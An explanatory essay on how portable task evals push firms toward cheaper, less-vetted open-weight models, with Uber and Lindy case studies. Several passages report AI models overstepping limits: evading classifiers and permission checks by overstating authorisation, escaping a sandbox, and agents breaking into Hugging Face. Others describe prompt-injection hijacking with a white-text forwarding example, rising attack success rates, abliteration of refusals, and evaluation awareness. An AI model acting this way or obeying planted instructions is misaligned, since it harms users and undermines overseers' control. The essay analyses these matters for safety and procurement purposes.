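# How Portable Task-Specific Evals Drive Firms Toward Cheaper, Less-Vetted Open-Weight Models

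## Task evals, open-weight models and safety vetting

A task eval is a set of cases from a company's own work, with a scoring rule, that the company uses to measure how well an AI model does that work. Companies generally build task evals to find and fix faults in their own AI tools. They can also run the same evals on models from rival suppliers, compare scores and prices, and move the work to the cheapest model that passes. Replacing the model that does a task with another model is called substitution.

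Some of the cheap candidates are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The leading closed models, which customers can reach only through the developer or its licensed hosts, come with long published safety reports. Some open-weight developers publish almost no safety reporting. A company that picks its model by task eval alone could therefore lose safety behaviour without noticing, because it never measured that behaviour. How often that happens depends on how companies choose models and how the cheaper models behave.

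### From a pile of emails to a score

A furniture retailer might get a few thousand customer emails a day and want a model to sort them into five queues: refunds, deliveries, faulty goods, legal complaints and general questions. Two experienced support workers each assign 300 old emails to queues. They then argue out their disagreements and, in a few cases, define a queue more clearly as a result. The 300 emails and their agreed answers are the eval's cases, a collection that OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025), a primer for managers, calls a "golden set". The primer also recommends reading 50 to 100 outputs from an early version of the system and listing each kind of error and how often it occurs. The retailer does so, finds that the model sends furious refund requests to the legal queue, and adds more of these requests to the set.

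The retailer then needs a scoring rule. A model gets one point for each email it puts in the right queue, and passes if it scores at least 95% and misplaces no legal complaints. Each email has one right answer, so ordinary software can score the results. If the retailer also wanted draft replies, it would need a written rubric and probably a second model to grade the replies against it. OpenAI advises having a human expert regularly audit any such grader.

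An eval harness is the software that runs a task eval on a model and records the scores. For each of the 300 emails, the retailer's harness pastes the text into a fixed prompt that lists the queues and sends it to the model. It then reads the queue name from the reply, compares it with the support workers' answer, and stores the result with the cost and response time. At the end, it adds everything up. Uber, among others, has built a harness for its own work.

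The retailer owns the emails and the scoring rule, and neither depends on who made the model. Its harness reaches models through a gateway, software that gives a company one interface to many models, so an engineer can get scores for another model by changing the model's name in a setting and running the harness again. An eval is portable if a company can run it on any supplier's model with little change. OpenAI rightly describes the dataset behind a good eval as an asset that is "hard to copy", and that dataset is just as useful for judging OpenAI's competitors.

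Suppose the retailer's current closed model sorts 291 of the 300 emails correctly and costs $4 per thousand emails, while an open-weight model sorts 288 correctly and costs 40 cents per thousand. Both pass (assuming neither misplaces a legal complaint), and a gap of three emails in 300 could easily be due to chance. Both are also Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other available model is better on one measure, such as cost, without being worse on another. A model that sorted 285 correctly for $2 per thousand would not be Pareto-optimal, because the open-weight model is more accurate and costs less. The retailer has a good reason to switch and will find no reason against it in its table of results.

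Portability has limits even here, because a prompt that staff have polished for months on one model may not suit another. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, had a similar problem with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 5–10% lower on mathematics benchmarks without an answer format that Z.ai supplies.

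### Who holds the weights

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights of a closed model stay on servers that the developer or a licensed host controls, and customers pay by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for download. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers.

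A company that doesn't want to run servers can buy model access from an inference provider, a business that runs models, often open-weight ones. Several providers can offer the same open-weight model, but their versions may differ slightly. CAISI, for instance, ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed form that stores numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that form to its users.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on data for a particular task or field. The retailer could fine-tune a small open-weight model on 50,000 emails that its staff have already sorted. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can also change behaviour unrelated to furniture.

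A router is software that chooses which model answers each request. It might send short, plain emails to a cheap model and long, complicated ones to an expensive model. A gateway passes each request to whichever model the company has named, but a router can repeatedly substitute one model for another without anyone deciding on each switch.

### What vetting consists of

Vetting is the safety testing and published reporting done on a model before a firm uses it. For a leading closed model, most of the public information about this is in the system card, a report the developer publishes with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, runs to more than 200 pages. Anthropic replaced both models in November. The new card, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), has much the same headings.

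Much of the September card concerns misuse. Anthropic's staff judged that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. They also tested how it responded to harmful requests, both singly and over long conversations, and whether it refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects (over-refusal).

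The card also covers agent hijacking. An agent is a model that can use tools to read mail, run code or fill in forms. In a hijacking, instructions hidden in data, such as an email, lead the agent to act against its user. For example, a customer could write to the furniture retailer about a broken chair and include an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the last ten customers' messages to an outside address. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that agents generally receive their developer's instructions and outside data as one combined input, and that attackers exploit this lack of separation.

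To test for this, evaluators give an agent an ordinary job, plant an attack in the material it will read, and see whether it carries out the attacker's task. The attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that make a model misbehave, depends heavily on how hard the testers try. Working with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), CAISI wrote new attacks for one Claude model from October 2024 and raised the rate from 11% to 81%. That model is long out of date, but the result still shows that a low rate against stock attacks is weak evidence that a model can resist attack. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in coding, computer-use and browser settings, and also brought in outside attackers.

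Alignment tests check whether a model deceives its users, ignores explicit limits or claims to have finished work it has not done, even when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic ran an automated audit of Mythos 5.1's behaviour and monitored its own staff's use of the model. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored, Anthropic detected the model getting around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

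Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, and outside testers played a smaller part. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a researcher. It assessed whether the model could automate AI research, which matters a good deal for the world but has little bearing on a task like sorting emails. METR stated that it was not checking compliance with Anthropic's thresholds. Another outside partner found a problem closer to a firm's concerns when the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox (a sealed test environment) to read files outside it. OpenAI's practice is similar. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on prompt injection, obeying restrictions, deception and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). The outside alignment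 evaluators were UK AISI and Apollo Research.

This evidence does not guarantee safety, partly because models can now often tell when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong user cheema (2026), examines the November card on this point. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's graders found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, so readers cannot tell how far to discount the good results.

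### Safeguards in the weights and around them

Model-level safeguards are safety behaviours that developers train into a model, such as refusing harmful requests. System-level safeguards are those a host runs around the model, such as classifiers that block dangerous inputs or outputs. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so their safeguards differ only at the system level. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone and Mythos, which has looser safeguards, to organisations it has approved.

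Anthropic says that a probe monitors Fable's internal activity and flags any traffic that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate classifier model then evaluates the flagged exchange, and on most interfaces an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests that the system blocks. As a result, Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, although its weights are those of the strongest cyber model Anthropic had released up to then. The safeguards also catch some harmless requests by mistake. When Anthropic introduced the arrangement in June, it reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

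A firm that downloads an open-weight model gets its model-level safeguards, because they are in the weights. It gets no system-level safeguards unless it builds or buys some. The model-level safeguards are also easier to lose once the weights have been downloaded. CAISI cites abliteration, a technique that removes a model's refusal behaviour. It warns that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards resist clever prompts.

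When a firm uses an inference provider, the model-level safeguards again come with the weights, unless the provider has altered them, and the provider chooses the system-level safeguards. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with nothing added, to match what a self-hosting firm would have. It cautions that results may differ on Z.ai's own service and on third-party hosts, especially for security and safeguards. A safety result therefore applies to a model as a particular host runs it, and a firm that switches from a closed model to an open-weight one changes both the model and the protections around it.

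### Who gets hurt when safety fails

It helps to divide safety into three properties, because they protect different people.

Refusing misuse means declining to help a user who wants to do harm. When a model fails to refuse, the victims are mostly outsiders, such as the owner of a network that the user breaks into, though the firm that supplied the model may face legal trouble. Refusal matters a great deal for a chatbot open to the public and much less for an email sorter that only the retailer's own software can reach.

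A model that resists hijacking protects the firm and its customers. The attacks CAISI has tried include getting a model to send all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, run a program from an untrusted address, and email a suspicious link to everyone the user is due to meet. The retailer's sorter is exposed to hijacking because strangers write everything it reads. The worst outcome is a misfiled email as long as the sorter can only name a queue, but if the retailer later lets it look up orders and send replies, a successful attacker could do both.

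A model can behave dishonestly or exceed its authorised limits even when nobody is trying to misuse it. The firm suffers first if it relies on a false report of finished work, and outsiders can suffer when an agent enters systems without permission. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its permitted target. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in production, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

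A model can improve on one of these properties and get worse on another. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model yet on an external test of hidden instructions, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models and was less honest under pressure.

For the same reason, "less-vetted" should describe only how much testing and reporting exists for a model. Whether less-vetted models behave worse is a separate empirical question. Z.ai reported no results for GLM-5.2 on safeguards or agent security, so at its release in June the model was less vetted than any of the Claude or GPT models discussed here. CAISI's report, dated three weeks later, found a mixed record, and GLM-5.2 became better vetted without any change to its weights. Heavy vetting can also produce unfavorable results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports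 that, in agent tests without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. Buyers can weigh that result because Anthropic ran the test and published it.

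## Why a reusable eval makes switching cheap, and what it leaves out of the choice

A firm that has used one model for a year has usually spent money on work that it can't reuse with another model. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of the economic theory, defines a switching cost as the cost of repeating for a new seller an investment the buyer made specifically for the old one. Prompts tuned to one model are an investment of this kind, but a portable task eval isn't, because the firm can reuse it to test other models.

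An eval also reduces uncertainty about models the firm has never used. Farrell and Klemperer compare switching costs with experience goods, products whose quality buyers discover only after buying them. Buyers tend to stay with a brand they have tried and liked. For a firm without evals, a language model is close to an experience good. The firm may learn that a model mishandles refund requests, for example, only when customers complain. *Own Your Models*, a sales page from AE Studio, which builds evals, attributes firms' loyalty to closed models to this uncertainty and promises to "turn that risk into a measurement".

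### When a switch pays

A firm gains by switching models if S > C + pL. Here S is the total saving over the time the firm expects to use the new model, C is the cost of checking that model, p is the chance that a model that passes the check still has a costly fault, and L is the loss that fault would cause. The firm also has to build the eval harness, at a one-time cost F. Building it makes sense if n(S − C − pL) > F, where n is the number of switches the firm expects to make.

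In an example with invented figures, an insurer uses a model to summarise claims. Its harness, including the labelled cases, costs $60,000, and checking each new model costs $5,000. Every few months, a new model comes out that would save the insurer a further $25,000. For now, the example assumes that the check catches every fault. A single switch saves $25,000 but costs $65,000, so the harness isn't worth building for one switch. Three switches break even, and four leave the insurer $20,000 ahead. Once the harness is built, the $60,000 is spent whether or not the insurer switches again, so each later switch is worth $20,000 after paying for the check.

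Suppose that one new model in ten has a fault that would cost the insurer $300,000. Switching without a check would save $25,000 but carry an expected loss of $30,000, so the insurer would do better to keep its current model. If the check catches nine out of ten such faults, only about 1.1% of the models that pass are faulty, and the expected loss falls to about $3,300. A switch is then worth about $16,700, and four switches still cover the cost of the harness. In this example, the eval matters mainly because it makes switching profitable on average.

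The right-hand side should also include the other costs of moving. LightSource, a procurement-software company and committed user of evals, reports in a July 2026 essay that switching takes it "days, not quarters", but the essay also lists prompt rewrites, lost volume discounts and evals that go stale. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) adds two more costs for firms that run agents. Suppliers use different formats for calling tools, which means adapter work, and memory stored on a supplier's servers is expensive to move. These costs can rise even while token prices fall.

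Switching suppliers partway through a long conversation adds another cost. Suppliers keep a processed copy of text that a model has recently read (a cache) and charge much less when the customer sends the same text again. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared the cost of continuing a conversation with one supplier against sending the whole history to another. The first message to the new supplier cost about 13 times as much for a history of 10,000 tokens and about 26 times as much for 200,000, even though the new supplier was 44–47% cheaper when neither had the text in its cache. A firm can therefore avoid most of this cost by finishing open conversations on the old model and starting new ones on the new model. The cost hardly matters for an email sorter that reads each message once.

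Buyers may not switch models even when switching is technically easy. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), a study of daily usage in early 2025, found persistent demand for Anthropic's models although they cost more than a strong Google rival and switching looked easy. The study suggests branding or better integration with coding tools as possible reasons.

A firm can also profit from an eval without switching models. In Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model, two sellers have the same costs, and a buyer who already uses one must pay s to switch to the other. The current seller can charge almost as much as its rival's cost plus s before the buyer leaves. If the rival's cost is $2 and s is $3, the ceiling is $5, and an eval that cuts s to $1 lowers the ceiling to $3. Sellers in the model also compete for new buyers with introductory discounts worth s, so a lower s helps a buyer who is already locked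 in more than one who is just starting. LightSource likewise says that a supplier will offer a better discount if it knows the customer could move a fifth of its traffic within two weeks. Counting only completed switches therefore misses part of evals' effect on the market.

### The cheapest model that passes

The condition for switching gives a firm a reason to compare models often, but it doesn't determine how the firm chooses among them. The standard advice, given in OpenAI's developer guide *Model selection*, is to reach an accuracy target first and then maintain that accuracy with the cheapest, fastest model possible. The target is based on the cost of errors. In the guide's example, a correct classification of a news article saves $50 and a wrong one costs $300, so a model with accuracy a breaks even when 50a = 300(1 − a), or at about 86%. The guide recommends aiming for 90% or more.

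Leaving speed aside, the firm should choose the cheapest model that reaches the minimum score on its eval. Each model also takes unsafe actions at some rate, but that rate isn't part of the rule. Two models with the same cost and score are equally good choices under this rule, even if one leaks customers' addresses every day and the other never does. Whether the rule leads firms to less safe models therefore depends entirely on which models are cheap and good at the task.

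Suppose the furniture retailer now wants an agent that looks up orders, answers customers and issues refunds. The retailer is considering three models and requires a score of at least 0.89. These figures are also invented.

| Model | Cost per 100 tasks | Task score | Tasks with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | 0.91 | 0.5% |
| B | $3 | 0.90 | 1% |
| C | $1 | 0.90 | 6% |

All three pass, so the retailer picks C. If it also requires that no more than 2% of tasks involve an unsafe action, it picks B. Model B costs three times as much as C but 70% less than A, so the retailer keeps most of the saving and avoids five of every six unsafe actions C would have taken.

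A ceiling is a crude rule, and the retailer could instead put a price on unsafe actions. Moving from C to B costs $2 per 100 tasks and prevents five unsafe actions, or 40 cents each. Moving from B to A costs another $7 and prevents half an unsafe action, or $14 each. If an average unsafe action costs the retailer $5, B is the best choice. If it costs $20, the retailer should pay for A, and the 2% ceiling led to the wrong choice.

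The retailer weighs its own loss, though, not the customer's. When the agent sends a customer's address to a stranger, the customer may suffer badly while the retailer handles one more complaint. If the retailer expects to lose only 30 cents per unsafe action, it will choose C even after seeing every figure in the table. Measuring safety is enough to change the choice only when the buyer bears a considerable share of the harm, or when a regulator or a large customer makes the buyer care about safety.

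A firm can include safety in its eval. LightSource scores each new model on correctness, cost, speed and safety. AE Studio's published standard covers "quality, speed, and cost per task" but doesn't mention safety. The selection argument applies to firms that leave safety out, and we can't tell from theory how many do.

### Effort that moves to what is measured

A well-known model in economics seems to describe the same problem. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider an employer (the principal) who wants a worker (the agent) to do several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured results. The bonus increases the worker's total effort, but it also draws effort away from the unmeasured tasks. Teachers paid by test scores may neglect students' curiosity and writing, and factory workers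 paid by the piece may let quality slip or abuse the machines.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best bonus can be zero, even for a task that the employer measures well. For example, the owner of a house under renovation can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. The builder is willing to work a certain number of hours for a flat fee and doesn't mind how they are divided. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on punctuality pay more than an hour spent on detail, so the builder spends every hour on punctuality and the job becomes worthless. A flat fee does better because the builder will then divide the hours as the owner asks.

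The parallel with evals holds only in part, because a buyer choosing among A, B and C is selecting a finished product rather than motivating anyone. C will take unsafe actions in 6% of tasks whatever rule the retailer uses to choose. The remedy of weakening the incentive therefore has no counterpart here. Caring less about price would give the retailer no more reason to choose a safe model.

The 1991 model fits better at an earlier stage, when developers decide how to divide their staff's time. If most customers buy on price and task score, a developer gains by moving people from safety training to work that raises those scores. This shift would take years, and its size would depend on how much of the developer's revenue comes from such customers. The 1991 model also fits a firm that fine-tunes its own AI model to raise a score, because the training can change behaviour that the score does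 not cover.

Two of Holmstrom and Milgrom's other observations carry over more easily. The first is that when performance is hard to assess, employers use constraints instead of incentives, such as limits on what staff may do on company time. A rule that the agent may not issue refunds above $50 is a similar constraint, since it requires no measurement of the model. The 2% ceiling is a looser match because the retailer can apply it only after measuring unsafe actions. The second observation is that monitoring or a robust product design can secure quality when pay cannot. Similarly, a firm can put protections around a model it does not fully trust.

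### Where the argument weakens

The selection argument would matter much less if safer models also scored higher on tasks, because a minimum score would then also screen out unsafe models. The evidence on this is mixed. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024–25 and ranked them by capability (general knowledge and reasoning), task success (simulated retail customer service) and safety. A rank correlation of +1 means two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Capability had a correlation of +0.60 with task success. Its correlation with safety was −0.44 on a test of whether models blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, and +0.08 on resistance to jailbreaks. In a larger group of about 40 models, the two safety correlations were −0.16 and +0.34.

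These older models may not resemble today's, and chance could explain the shift between the two groups. It does seem clear that models of similar capability from different developers differed considerably in safety. Wang and colleagues looked for a direct link between task success and three agent-safety scores, after allowing for capability. They found none, although with about 20 models they could easily have missed a moderate one.

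Results from other benchmarks are mixed on whether more capable models are safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general quality and their reluctance to use dangerous tools. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models handle human-rights problems in people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. The best evidence that more capable models are safer comes from *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers over long tasks. It found that they generally were, and the pattern was especially clear among closed models. The open-weight models still acted on unverified assumptions and gave way to users who steered them towards harm.

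Even a solid positive correlation would give a buyer only limited help in choosing a safer model. A correlation of +0.34 leaves nearly nine-tenths of the variation in safety rankings unexplained. The candidates that reach the final comparison also have similar task scores, like 0.90 and 0.91 in the invented table, so the buyer can learn little from the scores about which of them is safer. A minimum score is useful for removing very weak models, but it may also remove some well-behaved ones. On *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office agents, the model that best respected explicit prohibitions came 14th out of 16 overall.

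A task eval can sometimes also catch unsafe behaviour, because an unsafe action can make the agent fail the task. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, examined agents that change airline bookings for simulated customers. The benchmark's scorer compares the final booking database with the correct one, so an agent that makes a forbidden change usually fails. Of 189 successful runs with no outside protection, only 10 broke a rule. The pattern also depends on the model. Yu cites earlier runs of another model on the same benchmark in which 17 of 98 successes broke a rule.

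The overlap was also looser on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while reading material that contains planted attacks. Of 570 successful runs, 71 included an action that Yu's rules forbade. In 26 of those 71, the rules wrongly forbade something the user had asked for, so about 8% of successful runs had a more genuine violation.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found far more trouble on an older version of the customer-service benchmark, where 27–78% of successes hid a breach of procedure, depending on the model and the type of customer. In the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking on ordinary success (0.68 to 0.61), but Kimi scored higher when only successes without a breach were counted (0.27 to 0.16). A firm that relied on the ordinary score would have picked the wrong model.

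Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from what each counted. Yu checked the agent's actions, while Cao and colleagues also checked its words, so an invented company policy or a misstated refund counted as a breach even if the database ended up correct. They also counted unanswered questions and misread preferences, which are service failures more than safety failures. A second model judged the transcripts, and manual checks confirmed about nine in ten of its verdicts.

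An unsafe action therefore lowers the task score only if it changes something the scorer checks. If the retailer scores its agent on whether each customer got the right refund, an agent that forwards ten strangers' messages to an attacker and then pays the right refund earns full marks. The unsafe action also has to happen during the eval. A set of 300 ordinary emails contains no attacks, so a perfect score on it doesn't show how the agent would respond to an attack.

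### Protections the firm keeps when it switches

The choice of model matters less for safety if something outside the model stops unsafe actions. Yu tested a gate, a program that checks each action an agent attempts against written rules and blocks the forbidden ones. The agent ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and attacks succeeded in 12.4% of runs without the gate. Adding the gate stopped these attacks but also lowered the share of tasks completed from 35.5% to 32.2%. Completion fell much more on travel tasks, from 33.3% to 19.0%.

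A gate can even improve the task score when breaking a rule would spoil the result. In the airline tests in *NOMOS* (2026), a companion paper by Yu and two colleagues, a blocked agent could often look for a permitted way to finish the job. With the gate, the agent's chance of succeeding five times in a row, as a fraction of its chance of succeeding once, rose from 0.51 to 0.67.

A gate that stopped nine out of ten unsafe actions would cut the retailer's rate for model C from 6% to 0.6%, well under the ceiling. The retailer could then reasonably choose the cheapest model, provided that the gate did not push C's task score below 0.89. This works only for protections the retailer controls, since it loses a closed supplier's own classifiers when it switches. Rules also cover only what their author thought of. Yu wrote some of the AgentDojo rules with knowledge of the benchmark's attacks, so a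 gate may do worse against new ones, and a gate that checks actions will not detect an agent lying to a customer.

### Cheap models, open or closed

A firm that wants the lowest cost for a required task score selects without regard to a model's licence. It will take an open-weight model if that is the cheapest that passes, and a closed one otherwise. OpenAI's guide gives an example, with an older pair of models, in which the customer switches to a cheaper closed model and stays with OpenAI. A news classifier built on GPT-4o reached 91.5% accuracy at a cost of $11.92. A fine-tuned version of the smaller GPT-4o-mini matched that accuracy for $0.21, a saving of 98%.

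Evals help open-weight models to the extent that those models are cheap. Several companies can host the same weights and compete on price. In the price list that LightSource compiled in April 2026, DeepSeek v3.2 cost less than half as much as Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small closed model, and scored higher. A closed developer can end that advantage by cutting its price.

Some firms want open weights for reasons largely unrelated to the price per token. In its pitch, AE Studio mentions keeping data inside the customer's own systems and not depending on any one supplier's prices. A hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside company may run an open-weight model on its own servers even if a closed one is cheaper. An eval helps the hospital find out which open-weight model is good enough, but the hospital would have the same reason to want an open-weight model without the eval.

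## Company accounts of switching: Uber, Lindy, AT&T and Pinterest

Uber uses portable evals to choose models for its AI agents, which review code, repair failed software builds and investigate alerts. In *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, the Uber engineer Medisetty (2026) explains that staff build a benchmark from each agent's real work and run the agent in a harness that connects to every model, closed or open-weight, through the same interface. They move the agent to whichever model is Pareto-optimal, and they keep repeating the comparison because the best options change every few weeks.

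Several models are usually Pareto-optimal, so Uber still has to decide how much to pay for a better score, and Medisetty gives no rule for deciding. The method doesn't require choosing the cheapest model that passes, so a team that cared a lot about accuracy could follow it and keep an expensive closed model.

### How Uber scores a code reviewer

Uber's code-review agent, uReview, reads every pull request (a proposed change to the company's code). Agents now write more than 70% of these, so uReview mostly checks the work of other models. Staff built its benchmark from real pull requests with known bugs, which they graded easy, medium or hard. They score each model on precision, recall and F1, and also record cost per review, latency, timeouts and noise (presumably comments that waste a developer's time).

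Precision is the share of a model's comments that identify real bugs, and recall is the share of the real bugs that it finds. If a benchmark contains 100 bugs and a model leaves 80 comments, 60 of which each identify a different bug, its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.60. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives about 0.67. A model that found 95 of the bugs but left 1,000 comments would have an F1 of about 0.17, so a model can't get a good score by flagging everything.

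Uber tested ten configurations, and Medisetty reports that changing models raised F1 while "dramatically" reducing the cost per pull request. According to the newsletter writer Gergely in *The Pulse*, Uber's chart shows that the open-weight models cost at most $0.30 per review, while the frontier models cost between $0.50 and $2.50.

### Savings without a new model

Uber's best-known figures are a 34% fall in the cost per thousand model requests and a 52% fall in the cost per session. Both exclude savings from switching models. Uber's workload and models kept changing, so Medisetty held one model fixed from February to July to isolate the company's other savings. Both falls are measured from a peak, which for the cost per session came in June.

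Some accounts attribute Uber's savings at least partly to cheaper models. Gergely quotes both figures, puts open-weight models first in a list of explanations, and says they seem to be the biggest win. Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* correctly notes that the model stayed the same, but lists sending tasks to cheaper models among the ways Uber cut costs. Cheaper models may well have reduced Uber's total bill, but they can't explain a fall in the cost of using one unchanged model.

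Caching is one way a firm can save this much without switching. Storing a conversation in a supplier's cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price for five minutes or twice the normal price for an hour, and reading it back costs a tenth. If an engineer in a long session sends five messages ten minutes apart, the five-minute cache expires before each new message, so Uber pays 5 × 1.25 = 6.25 times the normal price of the history. With the one-hour cache it pays 2 + (4 × 0.1) = 2.4 times, or 62% less, ignoring the text that each message adds. Uber moved its engineers' sessions to the one-hour cache. It also set models to a medium level of reasoning by default and stopped loading long descriptions of every available tool at the start of each session.

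How much Uber saved by changing models is unclear. Its total AI spending has been roughly stable since April, although weekly agent requests grew 9.4 times between February and August. Model changes and other savings probably both contributed. Axios reports that Uber's chief technology officer named experiments with open-weight models as one factor. But Uber also switches between closed models. For example, its cost dashboard flags simple sessions that ran on Claude Opus when the cheaper Claude Sonnet would have been good enough.

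### Lindy's move to DeepSeek

Lindy is a much clearer example of substitution. The San Francisco startup sells an AI assistant that writes emails, manages calendars and prepares meetings. According to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, Lindy was spending more on Anthropic's models than on its payroll of over two dozen employees. In May and June 2026, it moved most of its traffic from Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini to DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek*, Lindy engineer Škvorc puts the saving on that traffic at about 90%.

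NPR reported that Lindy had moved 100% of its traffic to DeepSeek. Škvorc says, more carefully, that DeepSeek reached 100% of the traffic Lindy had meant to move. Customers can still choose Sonnet, and Lindy still uses it for some harder work.

Lindy began with offline evals, which replay real tasks through a model without involving users. Its engineers ran them on several candidates, including GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and tried the same model on different inference providers. DeepSeek did best on the work Lindy cared about. The engineers then used GEPA, which automatically rewrites prompts and keeps the versions that do well on the evals, to tune DeepSeek's prompts until its scores roughly matched the old setup's.

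Lindy waited until then to give the new model to a small share of users, including its own employees, who complain quickly and in detail. As it increased that share, it tracked online evals, which score the model on live traffic and so catch requests that nobody thought to put in the offline set. It also tracked retention, the share of customers who keep using the product. Customers who find an assistant slightly worse may use it less without ever complaining, so Škvorc recommends waiting for at least a few weeks of retention data.

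### A model that passed and then failed

Lindy was cautious partly because of experience. Earlier in its search, it had tried Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model did well in the offline evals but failed almost immediately when Lindy gave it to a small group of users. One user said it felt as if the assistant had had brain surgery overnight.

Škvorc doesn't say exactly what went wrong, but a good offline score can mislead in several ways. An eval usually scores each task separately, while a customer deals with the same assistant every day and notices changes in its tone or judgment. Old tasks may not resemble new ones. An average can also hide a serious fault in a few cases. In *Lindy Teammate*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast recorded in July 2026, Lindy's chief executive, Flo Crivello, said that the company's prompt optimiser counted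 every eval equally, and that the company was looking into giving important ones more weight.

Prompt tuning makes the problem worse. If engineers adjust a prompt until a model does well on a set of cases, the final score partly reflects how well the prompt fits those cases. The usual remedy is to keep some cases out of the tuning and score the finished system on them. A firm that skips this step can match its old model's score and still have a worse product.

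Lindy's small rollout exposed a problem that its offline evals had missed, but live use is much less likely to reveal some safety failures. If a hidden instruction in an email made Lindy's assistant forward a private thread to a stranger, the customer might never find out, and so would have no reason to leave. An online eval would catch the leak only if it sampled that task and its scoring rule covered unauthorised forwarding.

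### The same model on different hosts

Lindy also found that a model's score could change with the inference provider. It suspected that some providers were serving quantised (compressed) versions or had software faults. Škvorc concludes that a firm tests the model, the provider, the provider's software and the firm's own prompts as one system. He doesn't say how large the differences were, so it's hard to know how often they would change a firm's choice.

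The finding weakens one of the main attractions of open weights, which is that a buyer can move between hosts that compete on price. A host can cut its costs by compressing a model more heavily, and customers comparing prices may see no difference in the listing. A firm whose chosen model passed its eval on one host should rerun the eval when it moves to a cheaper host. It should probably also rerun it occasionally on the same host, since the host can change its software without changing the model's name.

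Safety results may not carry over between hosts either, as CAISI cautioned about GLM-5.2. Lindy's evidence covers only task scores, so we can't tell from it whether the providers with lower scores were also less safe.

### How much work a switch takes

Crivello told NPR that DeepSeek was ten times cheaper and that switching was "a very, very simple business decision". Making the switch still took a good deal of work. Škvorc says changing the model's name was easy, and the hard part was proving that users would still trust the assistant.

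Much of that work depended on tools Lindy already had. Crivello told The Cognitive Revolution that the company probably had more than a thousand evals, and it has an engineer working full-time on evals and monitoring. Lindy budgets about $10,000 to re-optimise its prompts for each major new model, because model families differ more than he had expected in how they interpret the same instructions. He added that the open-weight models all behave much like Claude, and he clearly thinks this is because their developers trained them on Claude's outputs. If he's right about the resemblance, moving from Claude to a Chinese model may take less prompt work than moving to another American one.

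Lindy says it saved millions of dollars, so it can easily afford to spend $10,000 per model to repeat the exercise whenever a promising one appears. The trade-off is different for smaller users. In Atomic Object's *How to Move an AI App from a Frontier Model to Open*, a developer at a software company describes moving a prototype that extracts and classifies information from documents. The developer reviewed a set of examples by hand, replayed them through GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi models, and changed one thing at a time so that the cause of any improvement was clear. Tuning the prompt fixed some errors and caused others. The developer eventually made the job easier by separating one step from the main workflow: working out how new information related to old.

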